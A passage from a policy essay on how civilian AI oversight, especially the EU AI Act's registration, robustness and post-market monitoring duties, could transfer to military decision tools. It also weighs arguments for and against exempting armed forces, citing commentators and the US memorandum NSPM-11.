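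Staged supervision could work for military tasks whose outcomes are soon known, such as forecasting demand for spare parts. Only cases with a confirmed outcome should count towards the next stage, and a tool should return to the first stage after a model update or a move to a new theatre. A person should approve every recommendation to attack, however long the tool's record is.

### What transfers to armed forces

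Secrecy is a weaker obstacle to supervising military AI than it seems, because the AI Act already provides for it. Police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database. When such an agency is the provider, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only supervisors with the right security clearance may read them. Defence ministries could use both arrangements to keep test results from an enemy, though supervision would be slower and more expensive because cleared specialists are scarce.

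Test results stay valid for less time when an adversary is trying to defeat the tool. Civilian systems face attackers too, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to corrupt their data or fool them with crafted inputs. But fraud is a peripheral problem for a bank, whereas an opposing army works full-time on defeating the tool. Armed forces can therefore adopt the civilian duty to reassess systems, but not the civilian intervals between reassessments.

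The lack of outcome data is more serious. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetimes, which assumes that someone can usually find out whether an output was correct, as a hospital does when it learns whether a patient had a tumour. After a strike, much of the evidence may be gone, so civilian methods that relax controls after a good record could relax them for a tool whose mistakes nobody confirmed. Military users therefore have to rely more than hospitals do on tests before use and exercises with planted errors.

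An outside regulator could not simply take over the regulation of military decision tools. The FDA neither builds nor buys the devices it authorises, while a defence ministry buys the tool, uses it and judges its own results. But a regulator inside the ministry can still be independent of operations. After a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry criticised how Britain managed the safety of its military aircraft. In 2010, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying separately from the commands that do it. A similar regulator for decision tools could inspect logs, draw audit samples and suspend a tool's certificate. It would still answer to the same defence secretary as the commands using the tools, so it would also need a way to report to the legislature.

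### Should armed forces be exempt?

Supporters of separate rules can point to real differences. Civilian law protects people from wrongful decisions about their lives, while an army in a lawful war deliberately kills enemy fighters. A fundamental rights assessment written for welfare offices would be a poor guide to whether an attack is proportionate. Civilian regulators also know little about air defence, and a wrong decision to withhold a tool could get soldiers killed. The EU has a constitutional reason too, since member states have kept national security for themselves.

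Armed forces are also subject to rules. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory". This is fair for missiles and aircraft, whose makers have worked to such standards for decades. It is less convincing for a language model that reached a million users within months of its release to them, under a strategy that treats many of those standards as possible obstacles.

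Critics of the exemption worry about military tools that later move into civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at that stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that military training data might not meet civilian standards. Gambula agrees that even brief civilian use brings a system under the Act, but enforcement depends on someone noticing that use. The European Defence Fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings with little data. No EU body has the authority to track the systems from such a project after it ends.

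The spread of military tools to the police is a good reason to keep records from the start, including the sources of the training data. A city that wanted to reuse a military tool could ask for those records and refuse the tool if they didn't exist. But this spread is not a strong reason to apply the whole Act to armies, since most of the harm from a targeting tool happens in war.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, objects that the government removed one framework without supplying another. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 contains none of the old framework's bans or minimum practices. This criticism was early, because EPIC wrote four days after the signing, when the replacement policy was not yet due, but it becomes stronger with each month that passes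 without a public policy. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the constitution also protects noncitizens in the country. Neither wording would do much for a family in Minab, whose protection depends on the law of war and on how carefully the military checks its targets.

The EU justified its exclusion by citing international law, and the United States cited a separate memorandum. This reasoning supports having different rules for the military, but only where those rules exist. An exemption from a civilian duty should therefore depend on having a military rule for the same duty, even if its requirements are different or classified. For example, a defence ministry that cannot allow appeals could be required to give families an explanation, and one that cannot publish an inventory could give it to cleared legislators.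 Nothing about war justifies giving an analyst who checks targets less training on the software than a clerk who checks benefit claims.
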